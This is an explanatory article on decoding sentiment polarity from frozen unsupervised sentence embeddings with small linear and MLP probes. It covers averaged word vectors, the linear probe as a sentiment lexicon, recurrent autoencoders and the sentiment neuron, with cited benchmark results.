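# Decoding sentiment from unsupervised sentence embeddings with small trained classifiers

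## What it means to decode sentiment from a sentence vector

A sentence embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that represents a sentence in a form software can compute with. The model or procedure that produces the list is called an encoder. Many encoders are unsupervised, meaning they learn from raw text alone, without sentiment labels or other human annotation. Decoding sentiment means training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the embedding whether a sentence is positive or negative, in order to test whether the embedding preserves that distinction.

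The probe predicts polarity, which is whether a sentence expresses a positive or a negative attitude. *Decoding Sentiment from Distributed Representations of Sentences* (Ponti, Vulić and Korhonen, 2017) defines it more precisely as the speaker's attitude to either the whole content of a text or one of the things it mentions, on a scale that can be as fine or coarse as needed. Researchers mostly use two classes and leave out neutral sentences.

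### From a review to a verdict

Take a line from a film review: "Too slow for a younger crowd, too shallow for an older one." The simplest encoder holds a table with a vector of, say, 300 numbers for every word, which it has learned from the company that words keep in a large body of text. It looks up the twelve words and averages their vectors coordinate by coordinate. Out come 300 numbers, and the order of the words is gone. Other encoders go through the sentence word by word, update a running vector as they go, and return its final state. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, write both kinds the same way:

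$$\mathrm{ENC}: \{w_1, \dots, w_N\} \mapsto \mathbf{s} \in \mathbb{R}^k$$

A sentence of any length $N$ goes in and $k$ numbers come out.

None of the numbers in a sentence vector is labelled "sentiment". The vectors for *slow* and *shallow* probably pull the average towards a region where complaints tend to lie, but locating that region requires examples. Researchers therefore train a probe to find it, using a few thousand sentences that people have already marked as positive or negative.

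This tests the vector rather than the probe's own grasp of English, mainly because the probe never receives any English. It gets only $k$ numbers and a label. If an encoder assigns the same vector to a positive review and a negative one, every possible probe must classify them the same way, so no probe can recover information the encoder has discarded. The encoder is also frozen, meaning it stays unchanged while the probe trains. If training could adjust the encoder too, the labels would push polarity into the vectors, and a good score would show what the encoder can learn from labels rather than what it had already captured. Ponti and colleagues keep their vectors fixed for this reason.

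The classifier's size also matters, though the difference between small and large is one of degree. A classifier with many parameters can do much of the work of inferring sentiment from whatever traces of words the vector contains. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) describes the danger as a probe that "learns the task" itself, so that a high score reflects the probe's training more than the vector's contents.

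### The procedure

1. Choose an encoder, and check what it learned from. If sentiment labels were among its training data, the result says nothing about unsupervised learning.
2. Encode every labelled sentence and store the vectors beside their labels.
3. Freeze: from here on, neither the encoder nor the stored vectors change.
4. Train the probe on one part of the labelled vectors. Use a separate part to choose its settings, such as the penalty on large weights.
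5. Score the probe on sentences that played no part in its training. With a small dataset, split it into ten parts and let each part take a turn as the test set.
6. Compare the score with baselines: always guessing the commoner class, a plain average of word vectors, and a random encoder, whose composition weights nobody has trained.

A probe's score means little without a comparison. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) imagines an experiment that returns 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. *SentEval* (Conneau and Kiela, 2018), which introduced a widely used testing toolkit, provides a real example. On MR, a set of about 11,000 film-review sentences split evenly between the classes, a linear probe reached 77.4% accuracy with averaged word vectors and 79.4% with vectors from skip-thought, a much more elaborate encoder that learns by predicting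 neighbouring sentences. The best system trained directly on the task reached 83.1%. Skip-thought therefore beat chance by about 29 points but word averaging by only two.

### Linear probes and MLP probes

A linear probe multiplies each coordinate of the vector by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and turns the total into a probability:

$$P(\text{positive} \mid \mathbf{s}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{s} + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

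The probe classifies a sentence as positive when $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{s} + b$ is above zero. It is trained to separate praise from complaints with one flat boundary, and $\mathbf{w}$ is the direction in which sentences become more positive. This is ordinary logistic regression. *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026) gives the version for several classes, where each class $c$ has its own weights $W_c$ and constant $b_c$, and the probabilities are proportional to $\exp(W_c\cdot\mathbf{s}+b_c)$. With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the differences between the weights and between the constants, so setting $\mathbf{w} = W_{\text{pos}} - W_{\text{neg}}$ and $b = b_{\text{pos}} - b_{\text{neg}}$ gives the formula above.

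An MLP probe (short for multi-layer perceptron) puts a hidden layer in between:

$$\mathbf{h} = g(A\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{c}), \qquad P(\text{positive} \mid \mathbf{s}) = \sigma(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h} + d)$$

Here $A$ is a weight matrix, $\mathbf{c}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ are vectors, $d$ is a constant, and $g$ is a nonlinear function applied to each hidden unit separately. Ponti and colleagues use 60 hidden units and the hyperbolic tangent for $g$. Adi and colleagues use as many hidden units as the input has coordinates, and $\max(0, z)$ for $g$. For a 300-dimensional vector, a linear probe has 301 parameters, while the 60-unit probe has about 18,000, which is more than the number of sentences in MR.

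A toy case shows what the hidden layer buys. Suppose a vector had just two coordinates: $x_1$ is $+1$ if the sentence contains a word of praise and $-1$ if it contains a word of blame, and $x_2$ is $+1$ normally and $-1$ if the sentence negates that word. Then "good" is $(1,1)$, "not bad" is $(-1,-1)$, "not good" is $(1,-1)$ and "bad" is $(-1,1)$. A linear probe that got "good" and "not bad" right would need $w_1+w_2+b>0$ and $-w_1-w_2+b>0$, and adding these gives $b>0$. Getting "not good" and "bad" right requires $b<0$ by the same argument. So no linear probe can classify all four, although the two numbers settle the polarity completely. Two hidden units are enough, with the score

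$$\max(0,\,x_1+x_2) + \max(0,\,-x_1-x_2) - 1,$$

which is $+1$ for "good" and "not bad" and $-1$ for the other two.

Real vectors are never this tidy, but the same reasoning applies. A linear probe may fail even though the vector encodes polarity, because extracting it may take nonlinear computation. An MLP probe may succeed partly because of computation it does itself, and later researchers added control tasks to address this concern. For averaged word vectors, the difference between the two probes is modest. Conneau and Kiela report that switching to an MLP adds 0.3 points on MR and 2 points on SST-2, another set of film-review sentences.

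### Recoverable, visible in the geometry, or in use

"Does the vector contain sentiment?" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one does not carry over to the others.

**Can a probe recover polarity?** The procedure above answers this and nothing more.

A linear probe can decode polarity from sentence vectors even when their cosine similarity barely reflects it. Search engines and clustering programs compare vectors directly instead of training a probe, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A probe can put all its weight on one helpful direction, but cosine similarity uses every coordinate without reweighting, so a distinction that accounts for little of the variation between vectors hardly affects it. Moghadasi (2026), in *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind*, measured both in eleven frozen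 encoders, some trained partly on human-labelled sentence pairs. Linear probes reached up to 91.3% on film reviews, but sentence pairs with the same polarity were on average only 0.003 to 0.064 more similar than pairs with opposite polarity. In the encoder that scored 91.3%, the direction separating the two classes accounted for 4.3% of the total variance.

The small similarity gap is hard to interpret because Moghadasi also found gaps of only 0.02 to 0.08 for topic, which these encoders are supposed to capture well. A more informative test used each review sentence as a query and ranked the rest by cosine similarity. The same encoder scored 64.3 on mean average precision, which measures how near the top the sentences of matching polarity come. A random order would score about 50. Cosine similarity therefore does reflect polarity, but much more weakly than one would expect from the probe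 result.

In *Learning Distributed Representations of Sentences from Unlabelled Data*, Hill, Cho and Korhonen (2016) found a related split a decade earlier. They tested the same encoders with trained classifiers and by comparing sentence vectors directly. Among the encoders trained on raw text, skip-thought did best when a classifier was trained on its vectors to label film and product reviews. Sums of word vectors did better when cosine similarity was checked against human judgements of how related two sentences are. The second test measured relatedness, not polarity, but the results showed that the best encoder for a trained classifier is not necessarily the best for direct comparison.

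**Does a model use the polarity?** This question applies only when the vector is part of a model that uses it for further computation, as in a language model but not in a simple average of word vectors. Belinkov points out that the probe is trained separately, after the model, so its success shows a correlation between vector and label but not whether the model uses polarity in its own predictions. *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (2025) found that probes on the middle layers of Llama language models detected polarity up to 14% more accurately than prompting did, which hints that what a probe can extract may differ from what a model uses. Answering the question requires an intervention such as ablation, which Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, apply alongside probes.

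### Where the practice came from

Researchers first trained classifiers on frozen sentence vectors to test the vectors' quality. Kiros, Zhu and colleagues (2015), in *Skip-Thought Vectors*, trained their encoder on 74 million sentences from about 11,000 novels, then proposed freezing it and using its vectors as features for any task. They used only linear classifiers, partly to judge the vectors as directly as possible and partly to make the work easy to repeat. On sentiment, the vectors did about as well as good word-counting methods. Other groups adopted the test, but each used its own text preparation, classifier and settings, and the datasets were small enough for such details to change the outcome. Conneau and Kiela wrote SentEval to standardize the test. The user supplies a function that turns sentences into vectors, and the toolkit fetches the data, trains a logistic regression or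 a one-hidden-layer MLP with standard settings, and reports the scores. Conneau, Kiela and colleagues (2017) had already used an early version in *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data*. SentEval's sentiment sets include MR, customer reviews (CR), and the two-class and five-class versions of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST-2 and SST-5). *Contrastive Prompting Enhances Sentence Embeddings in LLMs through Inference-Time Steering* (2025) still trains logistic regressions on most of these sets, now with vectors from large language models. Newer work often uses *MTEB* (2022), a broader benchmark that adds tasks such as retrieval. *ReverseEOL* (2026), for instance, uses its English part, where classification is one of five kinds of task.

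Probing tasks grew out of dissatisfaction with this kind of test. Adi and colleagues argued that a score on sentiment or question answering is too coarse to show what information a vector holds. They instead trained classifiers to predict simpler properties: a sentence's length, whether it contains a given word, and which of two words comes first. They assumed that if no classifier can learn to predict a property from the vector, the vector does not encode it in a useful way. Averaged word vectors scored 70% on the word-order test, even though averaging destroys order. The classifier also received the vectors of the two words, and because some words tend to precede others, it lost only about 3 points without the sentence vector. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector*, therefore gave their classifiers only the sentence vector. They defined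 a probing task as a classification problem about a simple linguistic property and built ten, including tasks on the tense of the main verb and the depth of the grammatical tree.

Conneau and colleagues classed sentiment with the downstream tasks, the practical jobs for which people want embeddings, rather than with their ten probing tasks. Ponti and colleagues likewise call it an extrinsic evaluation, although their question, how much polarity fixed vectors retain, is a probing question. The classifier may be trained the same way for either purpose, but the results are judged differently. Someone choosing an encoder for a review site can simply take the highest score, whereas someone studying what the vector holds also has to know what information produced the score. That is hard to establish for polarity because so many different cues reveal it. For their tense task, Conneau and colleagues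 made sure that no target verb form appeared in both the training and the test sentences. The usual sentiment datasets have no such safeguard, so a word like *shallow* can appear in both, and a probe can do well by detecting it. Conneau and colleagues also compared more than 40 sets of embeddings and found that those from which a probe could best tell which words a sentence contained tended to do better on every downstream task, including sentiment. A good polarity score may therefore depend largely on what the vector encodes about individual words, and rather little on anything it encodes about how the sentence combines them.

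## Averaged word vectors

An average of word vectors contains only information from the individual words, so it shows how well a probe can classify sentiment from those words alone. Such probes do surprisingly well. In almost every language, summed skip-gram vectors came close to the top among the unsupervised encoders that Ponti and colleagues compared.

### How skip-gram makes a word vector

Skip-gram learns word vectors from raw text by predicting which words occur near each other. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) introduced its best-known form, skip-gram with negative sampling, and *word2vec Explained* (Goldberg and Levy, 2014) spelled out the derivation.

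The algorithm turns the text into pairs of a word and a context word. With a window of two words on each side, the word "good" in "the soup was good but cold" gives the pairs (good, soup), (good, was), (good, but) and (good, cold). Every word $x$ has a vector $\mathbf{v}_x$ for its use as the centre word and a separate vector $\mathbf{u}_x$ for its use as context. Goldberg and Levy suggest that this is because a word rarely occurs near itself, but with a single vector the model could not give that pair a low score, since a vector's dot product with itself is never negative.

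The model's estimate that a pair $(x, c)$ really came from the text is

$$P(\text{real}\mid x,c)=\sigma(\mathbf{v}_x\cdot\mathbf{u}_c).$$

Training on real pairs alone would teach it nothing. It could make every vector identical and long, and once the dot products reached about 40, every pair would have a probability of practically 1. So for each real pair the algorithm makes up $k$ false ones, with random context words $c_1,\dots,c_k$, and maximizes

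$$\log\sigma(\mathbf{v}_x\cdot\mathbf{u}_c)+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\sigma(-\mathbf{v}_x\cdot\mathbf{u}_{c_i}).$$

Mikolov and colleagues found 5 to 20 false pairs useful for small corpora and 2 to 5 enough for large ones. They drew the false contexts in proportion to word frequency raised to the power 3/4, because that worked best. A word 100 times as common as another is drawn only about 32 times as often.

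Differentiating the objective shows what one training step, with step size $\eta$, does to the centre word:

$$\Delta\mathbf{v}_x=\eta\Big[\big(1-\sigma(\mathbf{v}_x\cdot\mathbf{u}_c)\big)\,\mathbf{u}_c-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma(\mathbf{v}_x\cdot\mathbf{u}_{c_i})\,\mathbf{u}_{c_i}\Big]$$

Training moves a word's vector towards its real context and away from the false ones, and moves it further when the model's estimate was further off. Words that share many contexts are moved in similar directions, so their vectors end up close together. Goldberg and Levy give much the same intuition, but they call it "very hand-wavy" and say they don't really know why the vectors turn out so well.

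Before forming any pairs, the algorithm also drops most occurrences of very common words. If a word makes up a share $f$ of the text, the algorithm drops each occurrence with probability $1-\sqrt{t/f}$, where $t$ is typically around $10^{-5}$. This speeds up training and improves the vectors of rare words, but it can also remove words that matter for sentiment. If "not" makes up 0.5% of a corpus, the algorithm drops about 96% of its occurrences, so "not good" usually produces the same training pairs as "good".

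### From words to a sentence

To represent a sentence $x_1,\dots,x_N$, the encoder averages its word vectors:

$$\mathbf{s}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{v}_{x_i}$$

Some researchers, including Ponti and colleagues, use the sum of the word vectors instead of the average. The sum points in the same direction and is $N$ times as long. Hill and colleagues also tried multiplying the vectors coordinate by coordinate and got very poor results.

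Mikolov and colleagues explain why adding word vectors can combine their meanings. A word's vector is related to the logarithm of the probabilities of the word's contexts, so adding two vectors roughly multiplies two probability distributions. The product is high only for contexts that suit both words. In their model, the sum of the vectors for "Russian" and "river" is close to the vector for "Volga River".

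A plain average gives "the" as much weight as "dreadful". Arora, Liang and Ma (2017), in *A Simple but Tough-to-Beat Baseline for Sentence Embeddings*, proposed a correction called smoothed inverse frequency, or SIF. If $p(x)$ is the word's share of a large corpus and $a$ is a small constant, then

$$\mathbf{s}'=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{a}{a+p(x_i)}\,\mathbf{v}_{x_i},\qquad \mathbf{s}_{\text{SIF}}=\mathbf{s}'-(\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{s}')\,\mathbf{q}.$$

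Here $\mathbf{q}$ is the top singular direction of a sample of such sentence vectors, the unit vector along which they are largest overall. It tends to reflect grammar and function words, so SIF subtracts each sentence vector's component along it. With $a=0.001$, a word that makes up 5% of all text gets a weight of 0.02, and one that occurs once in 100,000 words gets 0.99.

Arora and colleagues derive the weights from a model of how text is generated. In this model, each sentence has a hidden topic vector, and words whose vectors align with it are more likely to appear, but any word can also appear because it is common. The SIF vector is then approximately the most probable topic vector given the words. The formula is not obviously good for polarity, because it estimates a sentence's topic rather than its attitude. With the same $a$, the word "not" keeps only a sixth of its weight if it makes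 up 0.5% of the text.

### The probe as a sentiment lexicon

A linear probe on an average can do only one kind of thing, and a line of algebra shows what it is. Put the average into the probe's score and move the sum outside:

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{s}+b=\mathbf{w}\cdot\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{v}_{x_i}\Big)+b=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\underbrace{(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}_{x_i}+b)}_{\ell(x_i)}$$

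The probe's score for a sentence is the average of its fixed scores for the individual words. The probe therefore amounts to a sentiment lexicon, a list of how positive each word is, and running the probe on each word alone produces that list.

Take "Plot drags but the actors shine", with invented scores:

| Word | plot | drags | but | the | actors | shine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score $\ell$ | −0.3 | −2.4 | −0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 3.3 |

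The scores add up to 0.6, so the average is 0.1 and the probability of a positive label is $\sigma(0.1)\approx 0.52$, which is only just positive. Replacing "shine" with "cope", which scores 0.6, lowers the average to −0.35 and the probability to 0.41. "The actors shine but plot drags" also averages 0.1 because it has the same six words as the original, although most readers would probably find it less favourable. For the same reason, no lexicon can handle negation properly, as a later section proves.

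The identity also holds, with small changes, for the variations above. With a sum instead of an average, the sentence's score is the sum of the word scores $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}_x$ plus $b$, so long sentences get more extreme scores. With SIF, each word still contributes a single number, $\frac{a}{a+p(x)}\,\mathbf{w}'\cdot\mathbf{v}_x$, where $\mathbf{w}'=\mathbf{w}-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{q})\,\mathbf{q}$.

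Unlike a lexicon that a person might write, this one comes from labels on whole sentences, so a neutral word can get a negative score just by appearing in many bad reviews. With 300-dimensional vectors, 301 numbers determine the score of every word in the vocabulary, so the probe cannot adjust the score of "drags" without also changing the scores of words with similar vectors. The benefit is that the probe can also score words that never occurred in a labelled sentence.

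Unlike a classifier on averaged vectors, one trained on plain word counts learns a separate weight for every word and has no information about words missing from its training data. Hill and colleagues trained logistic regressions on both kinds of input. Summed skip-gram vectors scored 73.6% on MR and 77.3% on CR. Word counts, which covered over 200,000 words and gave rarer words more weight, scored 73.7% and 79.2%. Reducing the words to a few hundred coordinates therefore made almost no difference on MR and lowered accuracy by about two points on CR. Skip-thought reached 76.5% on MR and 80.1% on CR after two weeks of training. CBOW, a close relative of skip-gram that predicts a word from its neighbours, matched skip-gram's scores after about two hours.

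The lexicon is also less stable than such accuracies suggest. In *Understanding the Downstream Instability of Word Embeddings*, Leszczynski, May and colleagues (2020) trained linear sentiment classifiers on frozen word vectors, retrained the vectors on slightly different text, and counted how many predictions changed. Adding 1% more text could change 15% of them. Predictions are most likely to change for sentences like the one above, where praise and blame nearly cancel, because small shifts in a few word scores are enough to flip the result. Larger vectors made predictions more stable. Across sentiment and other tasks, doubling the memory per word reduced the share of predictions that changed by about 1.3 percentage points on average, until the benefit levelled off.

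### Why "good" and "bad" end up close together

This approach depends on whether the word vectors allow a decent lexicon. One long-standing reason for doubt is that antonyms appear in similar contexts. For example, both "good" and "bad" can complete "The soup was ___". Skip-gram gives similar vectors to words that share contexts, so antonyms end up close together. *Refining Word Embeddings for Sentiment Analysis* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) lists "bad" and "lousy" among the ten nearest neighbours of "good". Averaged over a large lexicon, about 24% of a word's ten nearest neighbours had the opposite polarity.

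As with whole sentences, though, a probe can separate vectors that cosine similarity puts close together. Suppose that $\mathbf{v}_{\text{good}}=\mathbf{m}+\mathbf{d}$ and $\mathbf{v}_{\text{bad}}=\mathbf{m}-\mathbf{d}$, where $\mathbf{m}$ is what the two words share and $\mathbf{d}$ is at right angles to it and 0.4 times as long. Their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{|\mathbf{m}|^2-|\mathbf{d}|^2}{|\mathbf{m}|^2+|\mathbf{d}|^2}=\frac{1-0.16}{1+0.16}\approx 0.72,$$

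which makes them close neighbours. But a probe with weights along $\mathbf{d}$ and $b=0$ ignores $\mathbf{m}$ altogether and gives the two words opposite scores, and by lengthening $\mathbf{w}$ it can push those scores as far apart as it likes. What matters is that $\mathbf{d}$ points in roughly the same direction for "superb" and "dreadful", "tasty" and "bland", and hundreds of other pairs, so that one $\mathbf{w}$ serves them all.

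The training objective gives some reason to expect this. Let $P(c\mid x)$ be the share of $x$'s real pairs in which the context is $c$, and $P_n(c)$ the probability of drawing $c$ as a false context. If the vectors had enough coordinates to fit each pair independently, setting the derivative of the objective to zero would give

$$\mathbf{v}_x\cdot\mathbf{u}_c=\log\frac{P(c\mid x)}{k\,P_n(c)}.$$

Subtract the equation for "bad" from the one for "good", and the denominators cancel:

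$$(\mathbf{v}_{\text{good}}-\mathbf{v}_{\text{bad}})\cdot\mathbf{u}_c=\log\frac{P(c\mid\text{good})}{P(c\mid\text{bad})}$$

The difference between the two vectors therefore reflects only the contexts that are more common around one word than the other. "Soup" contributes about zero. If "refund" occurs four times as often around "bad", it contributes $-\log 4\approx-1.4$. "Refund" is presumably also more common around "dreadful" than "superb", so the difference between those two vectors should point in a partly similar direction. Real vectors have a few hundred coordinates and satisfy these equations only approximately, so this argument explains why they could encode polarity, but measurements are needed to show how much they retain.

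The most direct measurement comes from *Deep Unordered Composition Rivals Syntactic Methods for Text Classification* (Iyyer, Manjunatha and colleagues, 2015). They took an existing list of positive and negative words and looked up each word's vector from GloVe, another unsupervised algorithm, which fits vectors to counts of words occurring together. A logistic regression trained on 3,000 of these frozen vectors correctly classified over 95% of 1,000 other words. The test was fairly easy, because the list has no neutral words and some test words were probably closely related to training words. Still, GloVe was trained without sentiment labels, and a single linear boundary separated nearly all the words.

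*Ultradense Word Embeddings by Orthogonal Transformation* (2016) describes a method that uses a few hundred labelled words to learn a rotation concentrating sentiment in a single coordinate. Each word's value on that coordinate then serves as its score in a graded lexicon covering the whole vocabulary. Because a rotation preserves all lengths and angles, any polarity in that coordinate must have been in the original vectors.

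Sentiment is much harder to decode from sentences than from single words, as the scores in the seventies on MR show. Swapping one word in a sentence of $N$ words moves the average by only $1/N$ of the difference between the two word vectors. Iyyer and colleagues note that the average for "I really loved Rosamund Pike's performance…" barely changes when "despised" replaces "loved". A probe can amplify the difference, but it also amplifies the scores of all the other words. Sometimes even correct scores for every word give the wrong sentiment for the sentence, as in their example "You'll be more entertained getting hit by a bus".

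### Building sentiment into the word vectors

Some researchers changed the training to move the vectors for "good" and "bad" apart. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Sentiment-Specific Word Embedding for Twitter Sentiment Classification*, called the closeness of such words "a disaster for sentiment analysis". They started from a network that learns to give a short run of words a higher score than a copy whose middle word has been replaced at random, and added an output trained to match the tweet's emoticon. Their training set had 10 million tweets, half with happy emoticons and half with sad ones.

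On a standard Twitter test, a classifier using the new vectors reached a macro-F1 (the unweighted mean of the two classes' F1 scores) of 83.7, versus 73.2 with skip-gram vectors trained on the same tweets. With the new vectors, 77% of a word's hundred nearest neighbours shared its polarity, compared with 66% for skip-gram and 50% expected by chance.

The ten-point gain does not establish that the ordinary skip-gram vectors had lost the polarity, because some of it may come from extra labels rather than from any repair to the geometry. Emoticons are noisy sentiment labels, so the vectors trained with them are not unsupervised. The classifier on skip-gram vectors had about 3,600 labelled tweets to learn from, while the classifier on the emoticon-trained vectors also benefited from 10 million more.

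Yu and colleagues instead adjusted vectors that had already been trained. They ranked each emotive word's ten nearest neighbours by how closely their human ratings for pleasantness matched its own, then repeatedly replaced the word's vector with a weighted mean of itself and those neighbours, giving the best matches the most weight. The share of neighbours with the opposite polarity fell from 24% to 14%. Accuracy on SST-2, averaged over four kinds of neural network, rose by 1.7 points for skip-gram and 1.5 for GloVe. These gains are small compared with the change in neighbours, which fits the idea that trained classifiers were already compensating for much of the problem.

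### Deep averaging networks

By 2015, the best sentiment systems were neural networks that combined words in order or according to the sentence's grammatical tree. Iyyer and colleagues suspected that much of these networks' advantage came from having several nonlinear layers, not from syntax. To test this, they built the deep averaging network (DAN), which averages the word vectors and passes the result through three hidden layers before classifying it. During training, it drops 30% of the words at random. Because of the hidden layers, the score is no longer an average of word scores, but it still doesn't depend on word order.

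| System | MR | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average, random starting vectors | 76.2 | 81.4 |
| Plain average, GloVe starting vectors | 79.0 | 83.6 |
| Deep averaging network, GloVe starting vectors | 80.3 | 86.3 |
| Tree-LSTM, which follows the grammatical tree | – | 86.9 |
| Convolutional network, which reads short runs of words | 81.1 | 88.1 |

On SST-2, initializing the word vectors with GloVe raised the plain average's accuracy by 2.2 points, and adding hidden layers raised it by another 2.7. A network that followed each sentence's grammatical tree scored only 0.6 points higher than the DAN. The convolutional network scored higher still, but took about 18 times as long as the DAN per pass through the training data. Iyyer and colleagues also replaced "awesome" in "the film's performances were awesome" with increasingly negative words. The plain averages of these sentences barely differed,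 but each layer of the DAN widened the gap between the positive and negative versions.

None of these figures is a probe result, because training changed the word vectors too. Most of these systems also used SST's phrase labels. The figures are at best a rough upper bound for averages of frozen word vectors.

### Static averages today

Skip-gram and GloVe vectors are static, so a word has the same vector in every sentence. Most current encoders are contextual and compute each word's vector from the words around it. Moghadasi tested both kinds with the same protocol, a linear probe trained on 4,000 labelled sentences. GloVe vectors with SIF weighting scored 74.7% on SST-2 and 73.0% on MR, while eleven contextual encoders scored 77.4% to 91.3% on SST-2 and 76.3% to 85.9% on MR. The static baseline had only 100 coordinates, against 384 to 2,560 for the contextual encoders, so a larger one might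 have closed some of the gap. Conneau and Kiela's higher MR score for averaged word vectors suggests this, though they had more training sentences. A larger baseline is unlikely to have closed the whole gap, since the best contextual encoder was more than 16 points ahead on SST-2.

Static vectors remain attractive because they take little compute to use, and researchers now build them from the contextual encoders that displaced them. As *StaRSE* (2026) describes the method, Wada, Hirakawa and colleagues (2025), in *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation*, run many occurrences of each word through a pretrained sentence encoder and average the results into one vector per word. They then remove components irrelevant to sentence meaning and represent a sentence as the average of its word vectors. On some datasets this rivals SimCSE, a basic contextual encoder. They tested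 meaning in general rather than polarity. But the lexicon identity applies to these vectors as well as to skip-gram's, so better word vectors can give a linear probe better word scores, but still only one score per word.

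## Models that read words in order

Averaging gives "Plot drags but the actors shine" and "The actors shine but plot drags" the same vector. A recurrent network can tell them apart, because it reads one word at a time and updates a running vector, the hidden state, after each word:

$$\mathbf{h}_t=f(\mathbf{h}_{t-1},\mathbf{v}_{x_t}),\qquad \mathbf{h}_0=\mathbf{0},\qquad \mathbf{s}=\mathbf{h}_N$$

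The function $f$ has the same weights at every step, and the state after the last word usually becomes the sentence vector.

In a gated recurrent unit (GRU), the kind of network in the order-sensitive encoder that Ponti and colleagues tested, $f$ moves the old state part of the way towards a new candidate:

$$\mathbf{h}_t=\mathbf{h}_{t-1}+\mathbf{z}_t\odot\big(\tilde{\mathbf{h}}_t-\mathbf{h}_{t-1}\big)$$

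The network computes both the candidate $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}_t$ and the gate $\mathbf{z}_t$ from the current word and the previous state. The gate has a number between 0 and 1 for each coordinate, and $\odot$ denotes coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. Because the candidate depends on the previous state, "good" can have a different effect after "very" than after "not", depending on the network's training. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) works similarly but carries a second vector, the cell state, with separate gates for erasing and writing.

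The formula can also give earlier words too little weight in the final state. If the gate for some coordinate stayed at 0.1 throughout, the last word's candidate would enter the final state with weight 0.1, and the candidate from twenty words earlier with weight $0.1\times0.9^{20}\approx0.012$, about an eighth as much. A trained network can avoid this by nearly closing the gate on neutral words and opening it on "dreadful", but the architecture doesn't guarantee that it will.

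### The sequential denoising autoencoder

A recurrent encoder needs something to learn from, and without labels the most obvious task is to reproduce its own input. The sequential denoising autoencoder (SDAE), which Hill and colleagues introduced, makes this harder by damaging the sentence first:

1. Delete each word independently with probability $p_o$.
2. Divide the remaining words into non-overlapping pairs of neighbours, and swap each pair with probability $p_x$.
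3. Run the recurrent encoder over the damaged sentence and take its final hidden state as $\mathbf{s}$.
4. Have a second recurrent network, the decoder, generate the original sentence from $\mathbf{s}$, word by word.
5. Adjust both networks to reduce the reconstruction loss:

$$L=-\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},\mathbf{s})$$

During training, "Too slow for a younger crowd" might lose its "a" and have its first two words swapped, so that the encoder receives "slow Too for younger crowd". After training, the decoder is no longer needed, and the encoder turns undamaged sentences into vectors.

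Hill and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for the two noise probabilities and chose 0.1 for both. At 0.1, a twelve-word sentence loses 1.2 words on average, and about 15% of such sentences are unchanged. They chose the values using 500 sentence pairs that people had rated for relatedness, so they did not tune the noise for sentiment. Ponti and colleagues kept the same values, trained on Wikipedia and used a 2,400-dimensional hidden state as the sentence vector. Skip-thought needs running text because it predicts neighbouring sentences, but an SDAE can learn from isolated sentences, so it can train on social media posts.

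Reconstruction rewards the encoder for keeping polarity, since the decoder has to produce "good" or "bad" in the right place, but it gives polarity no special weight. Suppose that without $\mathbf{s}$, a decoder reconstructing "The soup was good on Tuesday" would assign equal probability to "good" and "bad", and equal probability to all seven days of the week. Storing the polarity then lowers the loss by one bit, while storing the day lowers it by $\log_2 7\approx2.8$ bits. If the vector has room for only one of them, storing the day gives the lower loss.

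The reconstruction loss doesn't favour sentence vectors that a small probe can read. If every sentence vector $\mathbf{s}$ is replaced with $\phi(\mathbf{s})$, where $\phi$ is any invertible function, and the decoder undoes $\phi$ before it starts, the loss stays the same. But if $\phi$ is nonlinear, a linear probe that worked on $\mathbf{s}$ may fail on $\phi(\mathbf{s})$. Real networks can't implement every $\phi$, and training may well favour convenient arrangements, so this argument doesn't predict that probes will fail, only that a low loss doesn't guarantee they can read polarity. In Hill and colleagues' 2016 comparison, the SDAE did worse on sentiment than summed word vectors unless it used pretrained word vectors.

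### The sentiment neuron

A language model instead predicts what comes next, and polarity is plausibly more useful for this task. If a review opens with a complaint, more complaints probably follow, so a single number that tracks the reviewer's attitude can improve many later predictions.

The best-known evidence comes from Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever's *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017). At OpenAI, they trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews, about 38 billion bytes of text, without using the star ratings. The network was a multiplicative LSTM (mLSTM) with one layer of 4,096 units. In their trials, this variant learned faster than an ordinary LSTM. The network read text one byte at a time, which for English mostly means one letter at a time, and predicted the next byte. One pass through the reviews took about a month on four graphics processors.

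To encode a sentence, they set the state to zero, ran the network over the text, took the final cell state and squashed each of its 4,096 values into the range from −1 to 1. They then froze these vectors and trained a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, minimizing

$$-\sum_i\log P(y_i\mid\mathbf{s}_i)+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{4096}|w_j|.$$

The penalty on absolute weights makes the probe sparse by driving many weights to exactly zero. Radford and colleagues chose this penalty because it worked better with very few labels. Their probe reached 91.8% on SST-2, compared with 90.2% for the previous best, an ensemble of 30 models. It needed only a few hundred labelled sentences to beat every earlier result on that dataset.

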